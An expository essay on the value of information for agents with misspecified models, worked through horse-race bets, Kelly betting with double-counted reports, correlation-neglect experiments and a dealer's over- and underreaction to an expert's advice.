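# When More Information Hurts an Agent with a Wrong Model of the World

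## Why free information cannot hurt an agent whose model is right

In decision theory, the value of information is the change in an agent's expected payoff from learning something before it chooses. The agent can be a person, a firm or a machine, as long as it has options, cares about the results, and has probabilities for whatever it does not know. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that such an agent, judging by its own probabilities, can never expect to lose by getting free information before it chooses. If those probabilities are also the true ones, it does not lose on average.

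Many agents have wrong probabilities. They believe in a misspecified model, one that does not match how their observations and payoffs come about. Such models are hard to avoid. Augenblick et al. (2025) propose that people cope with a complicated world by making assumptions that rule out some possibilities, because considering them all would take too much knowledge and calculation. These assumptions make learning feasible, but if they are false, what people learn may stay distorted in the long run, and free, true, relevant information can leave them worse off on average.

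### A bet on two horses

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth illustrates Good's theorem with a race between two horses, A and B, which are equally likely to win. A bettor can bet on A, bet on B, or not bet. A winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet costs 2.

Decision theorists call the unknown fact the state, which here is the winning horse. They call the three options actions, and each pair of an action and a state has a payoff. The bettor's probabilities before learning anything are the prior, which is 1/2 for each horse. A bet on either horse therefore has an expected payoff of 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 2 = −1/2. Keeping out has a payoff of 0, so the bettor keeps out.

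Now suppose the bettor can hear an accurate weather forecast for the day of the race, at no charge. Rain and sunshine are equally likely. Horse A wins with probability 3/4 in rain, and B wins with probability 3/4 in sunshine. The forecast is a signal, an observation whose probability depends on the state: rain comes with probability 3/4 if A is going to win and 1/4 if B is. Bayes's rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability after the signal:

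posterior of x after s = prior of x × probability of s in state x ÷ overall probability of s

After a forecast of rain, the posterior for A is 1/2 × 3/4 ÷ 1/2 = 3/4. A bet on A then has an expected payoff of 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4, and a bet on B has the same expected payoff after a forecast of sunshine. Using the forecast raises the bettor's expected payoff from 0 to 1/4, so the forecast is worth 1/4.

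Good's theorem is about expected results. A bettor who listens still loses one bet in four, and on those days would have done better not to bet. As Neth puts it, learning cannot make the agent *foreseeably* worse off, though anyone can have the bad luck to learn something true but misleading.

The forecast in the example has value because it changes what the bettor does. If p is the probability that a bet wins, its expected payoff is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is positive only when p is above 2/3, and the forecast moves the bettor's belief past that threshold. If the weather shifted the probability only to 0.6, the forecast would still be relevant to the race, but the bettor would stay out in both rain and sunshine, so the forecast would be worth nothing. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) generalizes this point. An agent's prior sits within a "confidence set"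 of beliefs at which its original choice is still best (here, every probability for A from 1/3 to 2/3), and information has positive value if and only if the posterior has some chance of landing outside that set.

### Good's proof

Good was answering a question that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had posed ten years earlier. If a probability is just a relation between a statement and some body of evidence, why should anyone prefer the probability that rests on more evidence? Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds that others had reached Good's answer before him. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a version in 1931, and L. J. Savage gave his own proof in 1954. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note that stayed unpublished until Brian Skyrms came across it in a Cambridge archive in 1986. Savage thought the result almost obvious because, in a passage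 quoted in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, "the person is free to ignore the observation". An agent that observes first can still make the choice it would have made at once, and gain just as much from it.

The proof takes a few lines. Write x for a state, s for a signal, a for an action and u(a, x) for the payoff. Let P(x) be the prior and P(s | x) the probability of the signal in each state. Define

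f(a, s) = Σₓ P(x) P(s | x) u(a, x)

This is the part of action a's expected payoff that comes from the occasions on which the signal is s. Added up over all the signals, it gives the ordinary expected payoff of a. An agent that chooses without the signal must take one action for every occasion, so the best it can do is

maxₐ Σₛ f(a, s)

An agent that waits can take a different action after each signal, and its expected payoff is

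Σₛ maxₐ f(a, s)

Call the best single action d₀ and the best action after signal s d(s). Since d(s) is the best action available at s, it does at least as well there as d₀ does:

f(d(s), s) ≥ f(d₀, s) for every signal s

Summing these inequalities over all the signals proves the theorem. The agent that waits does strictly better unless one action is best for every signal.

For the horse race, f has these values:

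| Action | Forecast of rain | Forecast of sunshine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 1/8 | −5/8 | −1/2 |
| Bet on B | −5/8 | 1/8 | −1/2 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the forecast, the bettor has to pick a whole row, and the best total is 0. With it, the bettor can pick the best entry in each column, for a total of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4.

The argument requires that the agent have the same actions, with the same payoffs, before and after the signal, and that its choice not influence the state. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes's rule (Neth's paper is about agents that are not certain of this), and it must have a single probability for each event. Some theorists allow an agent to hold a set of probability functions and to judge each option by its worst expected payoff across the set. Such an agent keeps the guarantee as long as it is free to ignore what it learns,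 which is the freedom Savage mentioned. If it is forced to act on the signal, free information can have negative value, according to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026).

### More informative signals

Good compared having a signal with having none. In 1951 the mathematician David Blackwell worked out how to compare two signals. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it by adding noise to the other, without observing the state again. Suppose the bettor misses the forecast and asks a friend, who heard it but repeats it wrongly one time in five. When the friend reports rain, the probability that A wins is 4/5 × 3/4 + 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.65. That is just under 2/3, so the bettor doesn't bet, and the noise has removed all the forecast's value.

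Liang (2022) proves Blackwell's theorem in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. The theorem is that the noisy signal is a garbling of the clear one if and only if, for every prior and every decision problem, an agent that maximises expected payoff does at least as well with the clear signal. One direction holds because an agent with the clear signal can add the noise privately and then do whatever it would have done with the noisy signal. For the other direction, Liang shows how to construct payoffs under which the agent does strictly better with a second signal if no added noise can turn the first signal into it.

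An agent whose model is right does at least as well with free information, but it may do no better. Liang compares one signal as accurate as the forecast with two independent signals of that accuracy. The two agree with probability 5/8, which raises the posterior to 9/10, and otherwise they cancel and leave it at 1/2. In the horse race, the bettor bets only when the two agree, and the second signal raises the expected payoff from 1/4 to 5/8 × 7/10 = 7/16. An agent that must name the winner, for a payoff of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, gains nothing from the second signal. It is right three times in four with either one signal or two, because the second is never strong enough to overturn the first.

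Many pairs of signals have no ranking in Blackwell's sense. In a three-horse race, one tipster might know only whether A will win and another only whether B will. Neither tip is a noisy copy of the other, and which is more useful depends on the bets on offer.

### True probabilities and the agent's own

In all of this a single set of probabilities has done two jobs. The agent used it to choose, and the proof used it to average the payoffs. To describe an agent with a wrong model, one has to separate the two. Let P now stand for the true probabilities and Q for the agent's, and let d₀ and d(s) be the choices that look best to the agent, by its own Q, without the signal and after signal s. The actual value of the information is

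Σₛ Σₓ P(x, s) [u(d(s), x) − u(d₀, x)]

where P(x, s) is the true probability that the state is x and the signal is s. The perceived value is the same sum with the agent's probabilities in place of the true ones:

Σₛ Σₓ Q(x, s) [u(d(s), x) − u(d₀, x)]

Good's proof applies without change to the perceived value, which therefore can never be negative. For the actual value, the proof fails at one step. It requires f(d(s), s) ≥ f(d₀, s) at every signal, with f computed from P, and justifies this by assuming that d(s) maximises f at that signal. But a misspecified agent picks the d(s) that maximises the f computed from Q, and at some signals this action can be worse than d₀ under the f computed from P. If the losses at those signals outweigh the gains at the others, the information harms the agent.

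Suppose the bettor still believes the 3/4 figures, but the weather actually makes no difference, so each horse wins half the time in both rain and sunshine. Without the forecast, the bettor doesn't bet and gets 0. With it, the bettor bets on every race and loses 1/2 on average. The forecast's actual value is −1/2, but its perceived value is still 1/4, and the bettor would pay up to that much for it.

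A wrong model makes the forecast harmful only if the error is large enough. Let r be the true probability that the horse favoured by the weather wins. The forecast's actual value is 3r − 2, which is negative only if r is below 2/3. A bettor who believes this probability is 3/4 when it is really 0.70 has a wrong model and overrates the forecast, but still profits from hearing it because its actual value is 0.10.

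Savage's argument does not protect the misspecified bettor. The bettor is free to ignore the forecast and would do better by ignoring it, but by the bettor's own reckoning there is never a reason to. An observer who knows P could see a reason. Neth mentions in a footnote that, as Good noted in 1974, the argument does not work when one person decides whether *another* should learn something before choosing. The actual value of information is the value that an observer who knows P would calculate on the bettor's behalf.

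Hosiasson had come close to this distinction in 1931, when she gave two arguments for preferring more evidence, both about a series of bets. In Torsell's reconstruction, one argument assumes that the bettor's probabilities equal the frequencies with which the events occur, so that P and Q agree in the notation above. It shows that a better-informed bettor actually gains at least as much as a less-informed one. The other argument drops that assumption and shows only that the expected gains, by the bettor's own probabilities, are at least as large.

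Blackwell's ranking fails along with Good's theorem when the agent's model is wrong. Suppose the bettor who wrongly trusts the weather gets the forecast from the friend who garbles one in five. The bettor knows the friend is unreliable, arrives at a probability of 0.65, and doesn't bet. The bettor gets 0 with the noisy report and −1/2 with the clear one, so the less informative signal is better here.

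The definition of perceived value used here assumes that the agent is confident in Q. How much such an agent would pay to replace Q is a separate question. *Rational Misspecification* (Eilat and Eliaz, 2025) gives an upper bound on what a misspecified decision-maker could think it would gain from a more accurate model. The bound is based on the largest regret consistent with the information the decision-maker already has.

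### What a wrong model learns from unlimited evidence

In many settings, enough evidence will correct a wrong prior, provided that the prior gives the truth some chance. But evidence cannot correct a model that rules the truth out. It can only change which of the remaining hypotheses the agent believes.

The answer depends on a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p over signals and a hypothesis q,

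D(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) ln [p(s) ÷ q(s)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p ‖ q) measures how badly q predicts data that come from p. It is the average, over signals drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio between a signal's probability under p and its probability under q. It is zero when the two distributions agree, positive when they differ, and infinite if q gives zero probability to something that p allows. It is not a distance, although people often talk about it as one, because D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p) generally differ.

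In an example from Liang, a source emits signals a and b, and the true probability of a is 2/3. The agent rules out that value and considers only 4/5 and 1/2, which it initially thinks are equally likely. The divergence of the truth from the 4/5 hypothesis is about 0.049, and from the 1/2 hypothesis about 0.057. (Liang gives these in base-ten logarithms, as 0.021 and 0.025.) The 4/5 hypothesis is closer to the truth, so the agent eventually becomes certain of it.

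After each signal, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that signal. Each a multiplies the odds in favour of 4/5 by 1.6, and each b multiplies them by 0.4. In logarithms, an a adds 0.470 and a b subtracts 0.916. Since a comes up two times in three, the average change per signal is about 0.008, which is the difference between the two divergences. By the law of large numbers, this small upward drift eventually outweighs the random fluctuations, and the odds grow without limit. This may take a very long run, because the drift is tiny next to jumps of 0.470 and 0.916. For the first few thousand signals, luck can push the agent a long way toward either hypothesis.

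Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, as observations accumulate, a misspecified learner's posterior becomes confined to a set Berk called the asymptotic carrier. In Liang's statement of the theorem for a finite list of hypotheses, this set consists of the hypotheses in the learner's model with the smallest divergence from the truth. The set can hold more than one hypothesis, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles within it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the analysis to much richer models and again found that belief concentrates near the points of smallest divergence.

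The surviving hypothesis is the one that predicts the signals best, regardless of payoffs, so it can still be a bad guide to action. Suppose Liang's example also includes a bet that pays 1 if the next signal is a and loses 3 if it is b, so that it is worth taking only if the probability of a is above 3/4. Before seeing any data, the agent averages its two hypotheses, 4/5 and 1/2, puts the probability of a at 0.65, and declines. At that point it values unlimited free data at 0.10, because it sees an even chance of learning that the bet is worth 0.20. After seeing the data, it is certain that the probability is 4/5 and accepts, but the true probability is 2/3, so it loses 1/3 per bet on average. If it had settled on 1/2, which predicts the signals less well, it would have kept declining and lost nothing.

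### Too little knowledge and too much

Before a particular decision, an agent could have different amounts of information, each containing the one before: no signal, one signal, two signals, and so on. The net payoff for each amount is the agent's actual expected payoff, with its choices made under Q and the payoffs averaged under P, minus the cost of the information. The optimal information is the amount with the highest net payoff. An agent with less than that has *suboptimal knowledge*, and an agent with more has *supraoptimal knowledge*. These are working definitions, not standard terms in decision theory, and they always refer to one agent facing one decision.

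The bettor with the right model who misses the forecast has suboptimal knowledge, at a cost of 1/4. The bettor who wrongly trusts the weather and hears the same forecast has supraoptimal knowledge, at a cost of 1/2. If information is free and the model is right, Good's and Blackwell's theorems imply that supraoptimal knowledge cannot reduce the payoff, because each larger amount of information is at least as good as the smaller amounts it contains. With a wrong model, the payoff may fall and then recover as information increases, so having a little more than the optimum can be worse than having a lot more.

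Even people whose model is right can have reasons to avoid information. Gathering it may take money, time or attention, and Neth remarks that nobody has to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner. Information can also be unpleasant, and a person might decline a medical result for that reason alone. Other players may also react to what someone learns. Wheeler recounts a game of Martin Osborne's in which two players who are both ignorant of the state get 2 each. If the second player learns the state and the first player knows this, the first switches to a safer move and the second gets at most 1.5. If the second player had learned it in secret, the payoff would have been 3, so the harm comes entirely from the first player's response. George Akerlof's used-car market works in a similar way, because buyers stay away when they know that the dealer knows which cars are bad. In a pure case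 of misspecification, the information is free, causes no distress and prompts no reaction from other players, and the agent loses only because of how it uses the information.

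## A bettor who counts one report several times

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys a second copy of the same issue to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells the example in a footnote warning against counting evidence twice. In Blackwell's sense, two copies are exactly as informative as one, since anyone with one copy can make another. A reader whose model is right does equally well with one copy or a hundred. If extra copies change a reader's results, the cause must be how he uses them.

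In the horse race, the bettor could only take or leave a bet of fixed size. The bettor in this section also chooses how much to stake, and he stakes more when he is more confident. This lets us measure too little and too much information on the same scale.

### How a bettor makes money grow

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler whose private wire brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them at the original odds. The teams are evenly matched, and bets pay even money. If the wire never errs, he bets everything he has on each game and doubles his money.

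Suppose instead that the wire is right 70% of the time. Staking everything still maximises the gambler's expected wealth, which after N bets is his starting wealth times 1.4 to the power N. But the first wrong message ruins him, and one is sure to come if he keeps playing. Kelly therefore looked at the long-run growth rate of the gambler's money. He measured it with base-two logarithms, so a rate of 1 bit per bet means the money doubles each time, and 0 means it stays level.

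At fair odds, a winning stake returns 1 ÷ P(x) for each unit bet on outcome x, which is 2 when the two outcomes are equally likely. The gambler can then divide all his money between the outcomes without being reckless. Putting 70 on A and 30 on B leaves him with 140 or 60, the same as if he had bet 40 on A and kept 60. Kelly proved that growth is fastest when the share on each outcome equals its probability given the signal. With probability one, a gambler who does this eventually gets and stays ahead of anyone who uses a different fixed division. Kelly acknowledged that if play stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how much the gambler minds being broke.

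### The value of a signal under a wrong model

A misspecified bettor follows Kelly's rule with his own probabilities. After signal s he puts a share Q(x | s) of his money on outcome x. Write o(x) for the return on each unit staked on x. The logarithm of his wealth is a sum over bets, so by the law of large numbers his growth rate settles at the true average of each bet's contribution:

growth with the signal = Σₛ Σₓ P(x, s) log₂ [Q(x | s) o(x)]

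growth without it = Σₓ P(x) log₂ [Q(x) o(x)]

The actual value of the signal is the difference. The odds cancel, which leaves

actual value = Σₛ Σₓ P(x, s) log₂ [Q(x | s) ÷ Q(x)]

To see where the value comes from, split the logarithm into three parts:

log₂ [Q(x | s) ÷ Q(x)] = log₂ [P(x | s) ÷ P(x)] − log₂ [P(x | s) ÷ Q(x | s)] + log₂ [P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

Averaged over the true probabilities, the leading part is the mutual information between signal and outcome, written I(X; S), which measures how much the signal reveals about the outcome. The other two parts are Kullback–Leibler divergences, here in bits. So

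actual value = I(X; S) − average D(true posterior ‖ his posterior) + D(true prior ‖ his prior)

Kemp and Bettencourt (2022), in *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments*, derive the growth rate at fair odds as the mutual information minus the average divergence of the posteriors. The value of a signal also includes the prior term because it is the change in growth rate, and a bettor with a wrong prior was already losing money before the signal came. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023), a work of biology, and *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that bet, both give the underlying rule that a bettor's money grows if his probabilities are closer to the truth, as measured by divergence, than those implied by the odds. Fair odds match the true probabilities, so a bettor with no signal can at best break even.

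Suppose a bettor thinks A has a probability of 0.8 when it is really 0.5. Without a signal, his growth rate is −0.322. If he gets a report that is right 70% of the time, and he knows its accuracy, his rate rises to −0.160. The report is worth 0.162 to him, compared with 0.119 to a bettor whose prior is right. In this kind of betting, any signal is worth at least as much to a bettor with a wrong prior as to one with the right prior, provided he knows how likely the signal is in each state. Q(x | s) ÷ Q(x) then equals P(s | x) ÷ Q(s), and the actual value is the mutual information plus the divergence between the true and expected frequencies of the signals. Neither term can be negative, so a Kelly bettor can lose from a signal only if he misjudges how likely it is in each state.

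### One report, several copies

Now let the bettor's prior be right, at 1/2 for each outcome. A source is right 70% of the time, and he receives n copies of its report, which he takes for n independent reports. Each copy multiplies his odds on the reported outcome by 7/3, so his posterior for that outcome is

q = 0.7ⁿ ÷ (0.7ⁿ + 0.3ⁿ)

The true posterior stays at 0.7 however many copies arrive. His growth rate is

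1 + 0.7 log₂ q + 0.3 log₂ (1 − q)

which is Kemp and Bettencourt's formula for two outcomes.

| Copies | His belief in the reported outcome | Perceived value, in bits per bet | Actual growth, in bits per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.219 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.305 | −0.209 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.381 | −0.515 |

The bettor does best with one copy of the report, which makes his money grow by about 8.6% per bet, compounded. With two copies it grows by 1.6%, and with three it shrinks by 13.5%, which is worse than if he had heard nothing. After 100 bets, he typically has about 3,700 times his original stake with one copy, about five times with two, and less than a millionth with three.

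The extra copies make him bet more, but he still loses three bets in ten. With one copy, a win multiplies his money by 1.40 and a loss multiplies it by 0.60. With three copies, a win multiplies it by 1.85 and a loss by only 0.15.

Meanwhile, the perceived value rises with every copy. Before the reports arrive, the bettor expects two independent sources to disagree 42% of the time, but even allowing for that, he thinks two reports are worth nearly twice as much as one. The copies never disagree, which anyone who kept a record would soon find suspicious. But the bettor's model gives copying zero probability, so he can never infer it using Bayes's rule.

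Missing the report lowers his growth rate by 0.119 bits per bet, the full mutual information. Having too little information can't lower it further, because a bettor with the right prior and no signal keeps his wealth constant. The loss from counting extra copies, however, has no limit. Once he is nearly certain, each further copy lowers his growth rate by about 0.37 bits, which is 0.3 × log₂ (7/3), because it cuts what he keeps after a wrong report to about three-sevenths of what it would have been.

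Overestimates and underestimates do more nearly equal harm when they are small. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) treats bets at even odds on events with a probability near one half. If the true probability is 1/2 + δ and the bettor's estimate is off by ξ in either direction, his growth rate is about 2(δ² − ξ²), in natural logarithms, as long as he still thinks he has an edge. An underestimate does no further damage once it reaches δ, because he stops betting, but larger overestimates keep lowering his growth rate. If he counts n copies of a weak source's report separately, his estimated edge rises from δ to about nδ. Two copies wipe out nearly all the growth, and three lose about three times what one copy gains.

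When the source is more accurate, the bettor can overcount its report more before he would be better off without it. If the source is right 90% of the time, his growth rate is 0.531 with one copy, 0.348 with two and 0.047 with three, and he does worse than he would with no report only when he counts a fourth.

### Sources that overlap in part

The same harm can come from a source that adds some information, such as a second newspaper that did some reporting of its own but took most of its story from the same news agency. More information can therefore hurt the bettor even if a second copy of a report doesn't count as more information.

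Suppose two sources are each right 70% of the time, and the second repeats the first one's report 70% of the time and otherwise reports independently. A bettor who knows this can raise his growth rate from 0.119 to 0.137 by listening to both. A bettor who believes the sources are independent gets only 0.082, so the second source harms him even though it adds information. At this accuracy, the second source harms him whenever it copies the first more than about 51% of the time.

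Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse this kind of overlap for a person, such as a doctor, who gets advice from an AI system. They calculate the actual benefit of an extra signal as the value it would add if the person used it optimally, minus a penalty for using it suboptimally. In the example above, the added value is 0.018 and the penalty is 0.055. Their model assumes correlation neglect, which means treating sources that share evidence as if they were independent. When the overlap is small, the advice helps despite this error. When the overlap is intermediate, the advice helps only if the AI system is capable enough to make up for the double counting, and weaker advice leaves the person worse off than no advice. When the overlap is large, either the person alone or the AI system alone does better than the person combining the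 advice with their own judgement.

### The same copies under other payoffs

The losses in the Kelly case depend on the bettor's freedom to stake almost everything. Kelly ended with the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

Suppose the bettor wins a fixed prize for naming the right outcome, and this source is all he has. Extra copies of its report then can't hurt him. With no report, he is right half the time. With one copy, he names the reported outcome and is right 70% of the time. With ten copies, he names the same outcome, so he is right just as often.

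Extra copies of a report can make the bettor less accurate if he has another source to weigh against it. Suppose the report's source is right 70% of the time and a second, independent source is right 80% of the time. One report from the weaker source multiplies the odds by 7/3, and the stronger source multiplies them by 4, so he follows the stronger one whenever they disagree and is right 80% of the time. If he counts the weaker report twice, it multiplies the odds by 49/9, or about 5.4, so he follows the weaker source instead and is right only 70% of the time.

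A fixed bet can reverse which is worse, missing a report or counting it more than once. Suppose the bettor may take a bet on A that wins 20 or loses 80, which pays on average only if the probability of A is above 0.8. After one report of A, he puts the probability at 0.7 and rightly declines. After two copies, he puts it at 0.845 and accepts, for a true expected payoff of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 80 = −10. He declines after reports of B, which come half the time, so his average payoff is −5. Missing the report would have cost him nothing, because a single copy never changes his decision. If the bet instead wins 20 or loses 30, it is worth taking above a probability of 0.6. He then accepts after a report of A, however many copies he has, and averages 2.5, so missing the report costs him 2.5 and duplicates cost nothing.

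| Payoff | No copy | One | Two | Three | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of wealth, in bits per bet | 0 | 0.119 | 0.023 | −0.209 | Falls without limit |
| Prize of 1 for naming the outcome | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bet on A: win 20 or lose 80 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Bet on A: win 20 or lose 30 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Penalty equal to the squared error of his stated probability | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.231 | −0.262 | −0.30 |

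When a fixed bet is worth taking only above some probability greater than one half, the effect of information depends on that threshold. If the threshold lies between the prior (0.5) and the true posterior (0.7), too little information hurts the bettor, who passes up a bet that one honest report would have justified. If it lies between the true posterior and the inflated one, too much information hurts, because double counting leads the bettor to take a bet that isn't worth taking. If the threshold is above the inflated posterior, neither changes the bettor's decision.

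Overcounting and undercounting a report can both hurt a bettor who adjusts his stakes continuously, because any change in his belief changes his bet. Overcounting hurts him more if his payoff lets him risk a great deal on a confident mistake. The squared penalty in the table caps that risk, but even there he loses 0.09 from the worst overcounting, compared with 0.04 from missing the report.

### Do people count reports twice?

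Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people make this mistake when they know exactly how their sources overlap. Their main experiments on individual beliefs had 234 subjects, mostly students at the University of Bonn. The subjects estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for closer estimates. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased signal. One group saw all four signals. Another saw A's signal and three averages, of A with B, A with C and A with D. The second group could work out the other three signals from these, so both groups had the same information.

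In one task the true number was 10, and the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best estimate is their average, 7.75. The group with overlapping messages saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88 because A's high signal is in all of them. The median estimate was 8 in the group with separate signals and 9.1 in the group with overlapping messages.

The two groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, in the direction expected from double counting. At the ordinary stakes, the group with overlapping messages earned about €2.70 less, almost half of what subjects earned on average beyond their attendance fee. Tripling the stakes made people spend longer on the tasks but didn't reduce the error. Enke and Zimmermann also scored each subject from 0, for full correction, to 1, for simply averaging the messages. The scores clustered near the two ends, so most people corrected for the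 overlap either almost fully or hardly at all.

This is good evidence that people make this mistake, but most of it doesn't show that extra information does harm. The group comparison holds the information constant and changes only its form. It also measures people's estimates, whereas the Kelly bettor's problem is overconfidence. The estimates of someone who ignores the overlap are right on average, but they move too much in response to A's signal.

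Still, the design implies that an extra message can hurt. If each computer's signal has a variance of 1 and we ignore the slight truncation of the signals, someone who averages all four overlapping messages has an expected squared error of 0.44. Leaving out A's own message and averaging the other three lowers the error to 0.33, because A's signal then gets less weight. But for someone who corrects for the overlap, adding A's message reduces the error from 0.33 to 0.25.

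Enke and Zimmermann came closer to a direct test in a simpler version with two computers, A and B. When subjects saw A's signal and the average of both signals, the neglect disappeared. Another 47 subjects received four messages made from the same two signals, including A's signal twice. The two extra messages contained nothing new and made the calculation no harder, but the neglect score rose by about 0.34. Average earnings were €12.52 with two messages and €11.08 with four.

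Subjects seem to have more trouble noticing the overlap than doing the arithmetic. Another group received both kinds of messages in turn and had to pay attention to which kind they were getting. Most of them gave correct estimates. Feedback helped less. In a trading experiment, subjects learned the true value and their own profits after every round, but they still neglected the overlap, which distorted prices.

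Enke and Zimmermann repeated the main comparison with 96 subjects, a known prior and a different payment rule. The groups differed significantly in seven of ten tasks, and neglect was typically milder, with a median score of 0.39 instead of 0.68. In *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016) found a related error. Subjects who divided money among assets tended to treat correlated returns as uncorrelated, although many also just split their money equally.

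In *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, Hossain and Okui (2019) found that subjects gave too much weight to signals with moderate or strong correlation, but too little to signals with weak correlation. Correlation neglect alone can't explain the underweighting. In the published version, Hossain and Okui (2024) attribute the pattern to both correlation neglect and mistakes about how much the signals vary. People who make both errors would be most at risk from sources that largely repeat one another, and would learn less than they could from sources that barely overlap.

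## A decision-maker who overreacts or underreacts to a signal

An agent overreacts to a signal when its belief moves further from the prior than the signal warrants. It underreacts when its belief moves in the right direction but not far enough. The bettor who mistook three copies of one report for three independent reports overreacted, because his belief rose from 0.5 to 0.927 when it should have risen only to 0.7. The two errors affect the value of information differently.

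Whitmeyer (2026), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, shows the difference with a choice between two actions. One pays 0 whatever happens. The other pays 20 in one state and loses 30 in the other, and the two states are equally likely. To give the numbers a setting, suppose that a dealer has to decide whether to buy a painting that may be a fake. She makes 20 if it is genuine and loses 30 if it is not. If b is the probability that it is genuine, buying has an expected payoff of

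20b − 30(1 − b) = 50b − 30

which is positive only when b is above 3/5. At the prior of 1/2 it is −5, so without advice she doesn't buy and gets 0.

### A lenient expert

An expert offers to look at the painting for free. He approves every genuine painting, but also seven fakes in nine, so he approves 8/9 of the paintings he sees. An approved painting is therefore genuine with probability 1/2 ÷ 8/9 = 9/16. This is below the 3/5 needed to justify buying, so a dealer who knows his approval rates never buys, and his advice is worth nothing to her.

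Suppose the dealer's belief rises to 5/8 after an approval, instead of 9/16. She could get this by applying Bayes's rule to a wrong model. If she thinks the expert approves only three fakes in five, her posterior is 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 5/8. She then expects to make 50 × 5/8 − 30 = 1.25 on an approved painting, and buys it. The true expected payoff is 50 × 9/16 − 30 = −1.875. Because the expert approves eight paintings in nine, she loses about 1.67 on average for each painting he sees, whereas without him she would lose nothing. Her model values his advice at 1 per painting, since she expects him to approve four in five.

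As with the bettor's fixed bets, the harm arises only because the threshold lies between the correct posterior and her own.

### A finer report for a sceptical dealer

A stricter expert approves every genuine painting and only one fake in three. He approves two thirds of all paintings, and an approved painting is genuine with probability 3/4. Buying an approved painting earns 7.5 on average, so a dealer who uses his report correctly averages 2/3 × 7.5 = 5.0 per painting.

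This time the dealer underreacts, so her belief moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior. She would do this if she wrongly thought that half the expert's reports were filled in at random, with the same overall share of approvals. After an approval her belief is 5/8, which is still above 3/5, so she buys. She averages 5.0, the same as a dealer who makes no mistake.

Then the expert starts to grade his approvals as "probably genuine" or "almost certainly genuine":

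| Report | Share of paintings | Correct belief | Her belief | True payoff from buying | Does she buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 | −30 | No |
| Probably genuine | 1/3 | 5/8 | 9/16 | 1.25 | No |
| Almost certainly genuine | 1/3 | 7/8 | 11/16 | 13.75 | Yes |

The graded report is more informative in Blackwell's sense, because anyone can recover the plain report by ignoring the grades. A dealer who updates correctly buys after either grade and still averages 5.0. The underreacting dealer turns down the "probably genuine" paintings and averages 13.75 ÷ 3 = 4.58. She would do better to ignore the grades, but given her beliefs, it makes sense not to buy after the lower grade.

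Overreacting to this expert would not have hurt the dealer. If her belief always moved twice as far as it should, but never went below 0 or above 1, she would buy after either grade and average 5.0.

### Compared with no signal at all

The graded report still leaves the underreacting dealer far better off than no report. With other signals and decisions she may gain nothing, but she can never do worse than she would with no signal. To see why, let d₀ be the best action at the prior and d the action the agent picks after a signal. Let g(b) be the expected gain, at belief b, from taking d instead of d₀. The function g is linear in b. It is zero or negative at the prior, where d₀ is best, and zero or positive at the agent's new belief, where the agent prefers d. If the agent underreacts, the correct posterior lies beyond the new belief on the line from the prior through that belief, so g is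 zero or positive there too.

An underreacting agent with the right prior therefore changes its action only when the correct posterior supports the change. The inequality in Good's proof, f(d(s), s) ≥ f(d₀, s), holds at every signal even though the agent's model is wrong. However, the agent can miss opportunities by keeping its original action or by not departing from it enough.

For an overreacting agent, the correct posterior lies between the prior and the new belief, and g can still be negative there. Some choice of payoffs always makes g negative, and scaling up those payoffs scales up the loss, so the loss has no upper limit across decision problems. With stakes a thousand times larger, the lenient expert would cost the dealer about 1,667 per painting.

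An underreacting agent's missed gains also grow with the stakes. Overreacting and underreacting by the same amount can fall equally short of the payoff from the best use of the signal. The two errors differ only when compared with having no signal, because underreacting forgoes a gain while overreacting can leave the agent worse off than it would be without the signal.

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin analysed this comparison in 1997 for an agent that has the right prior and uses Bayes's rule but may misunderstand how the signals arise. Braghieri (2023), in *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, extends the analysis to agents that may also have a wrong prior or break Bayes's rule. His example is a driver in Germany who mistakenly thinks she knows German. She reads *Ausfahrt* ("exit") as "entrance" and drives into oncoming traffic, so the signs have negative value for her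 even though they are perfectly informative.

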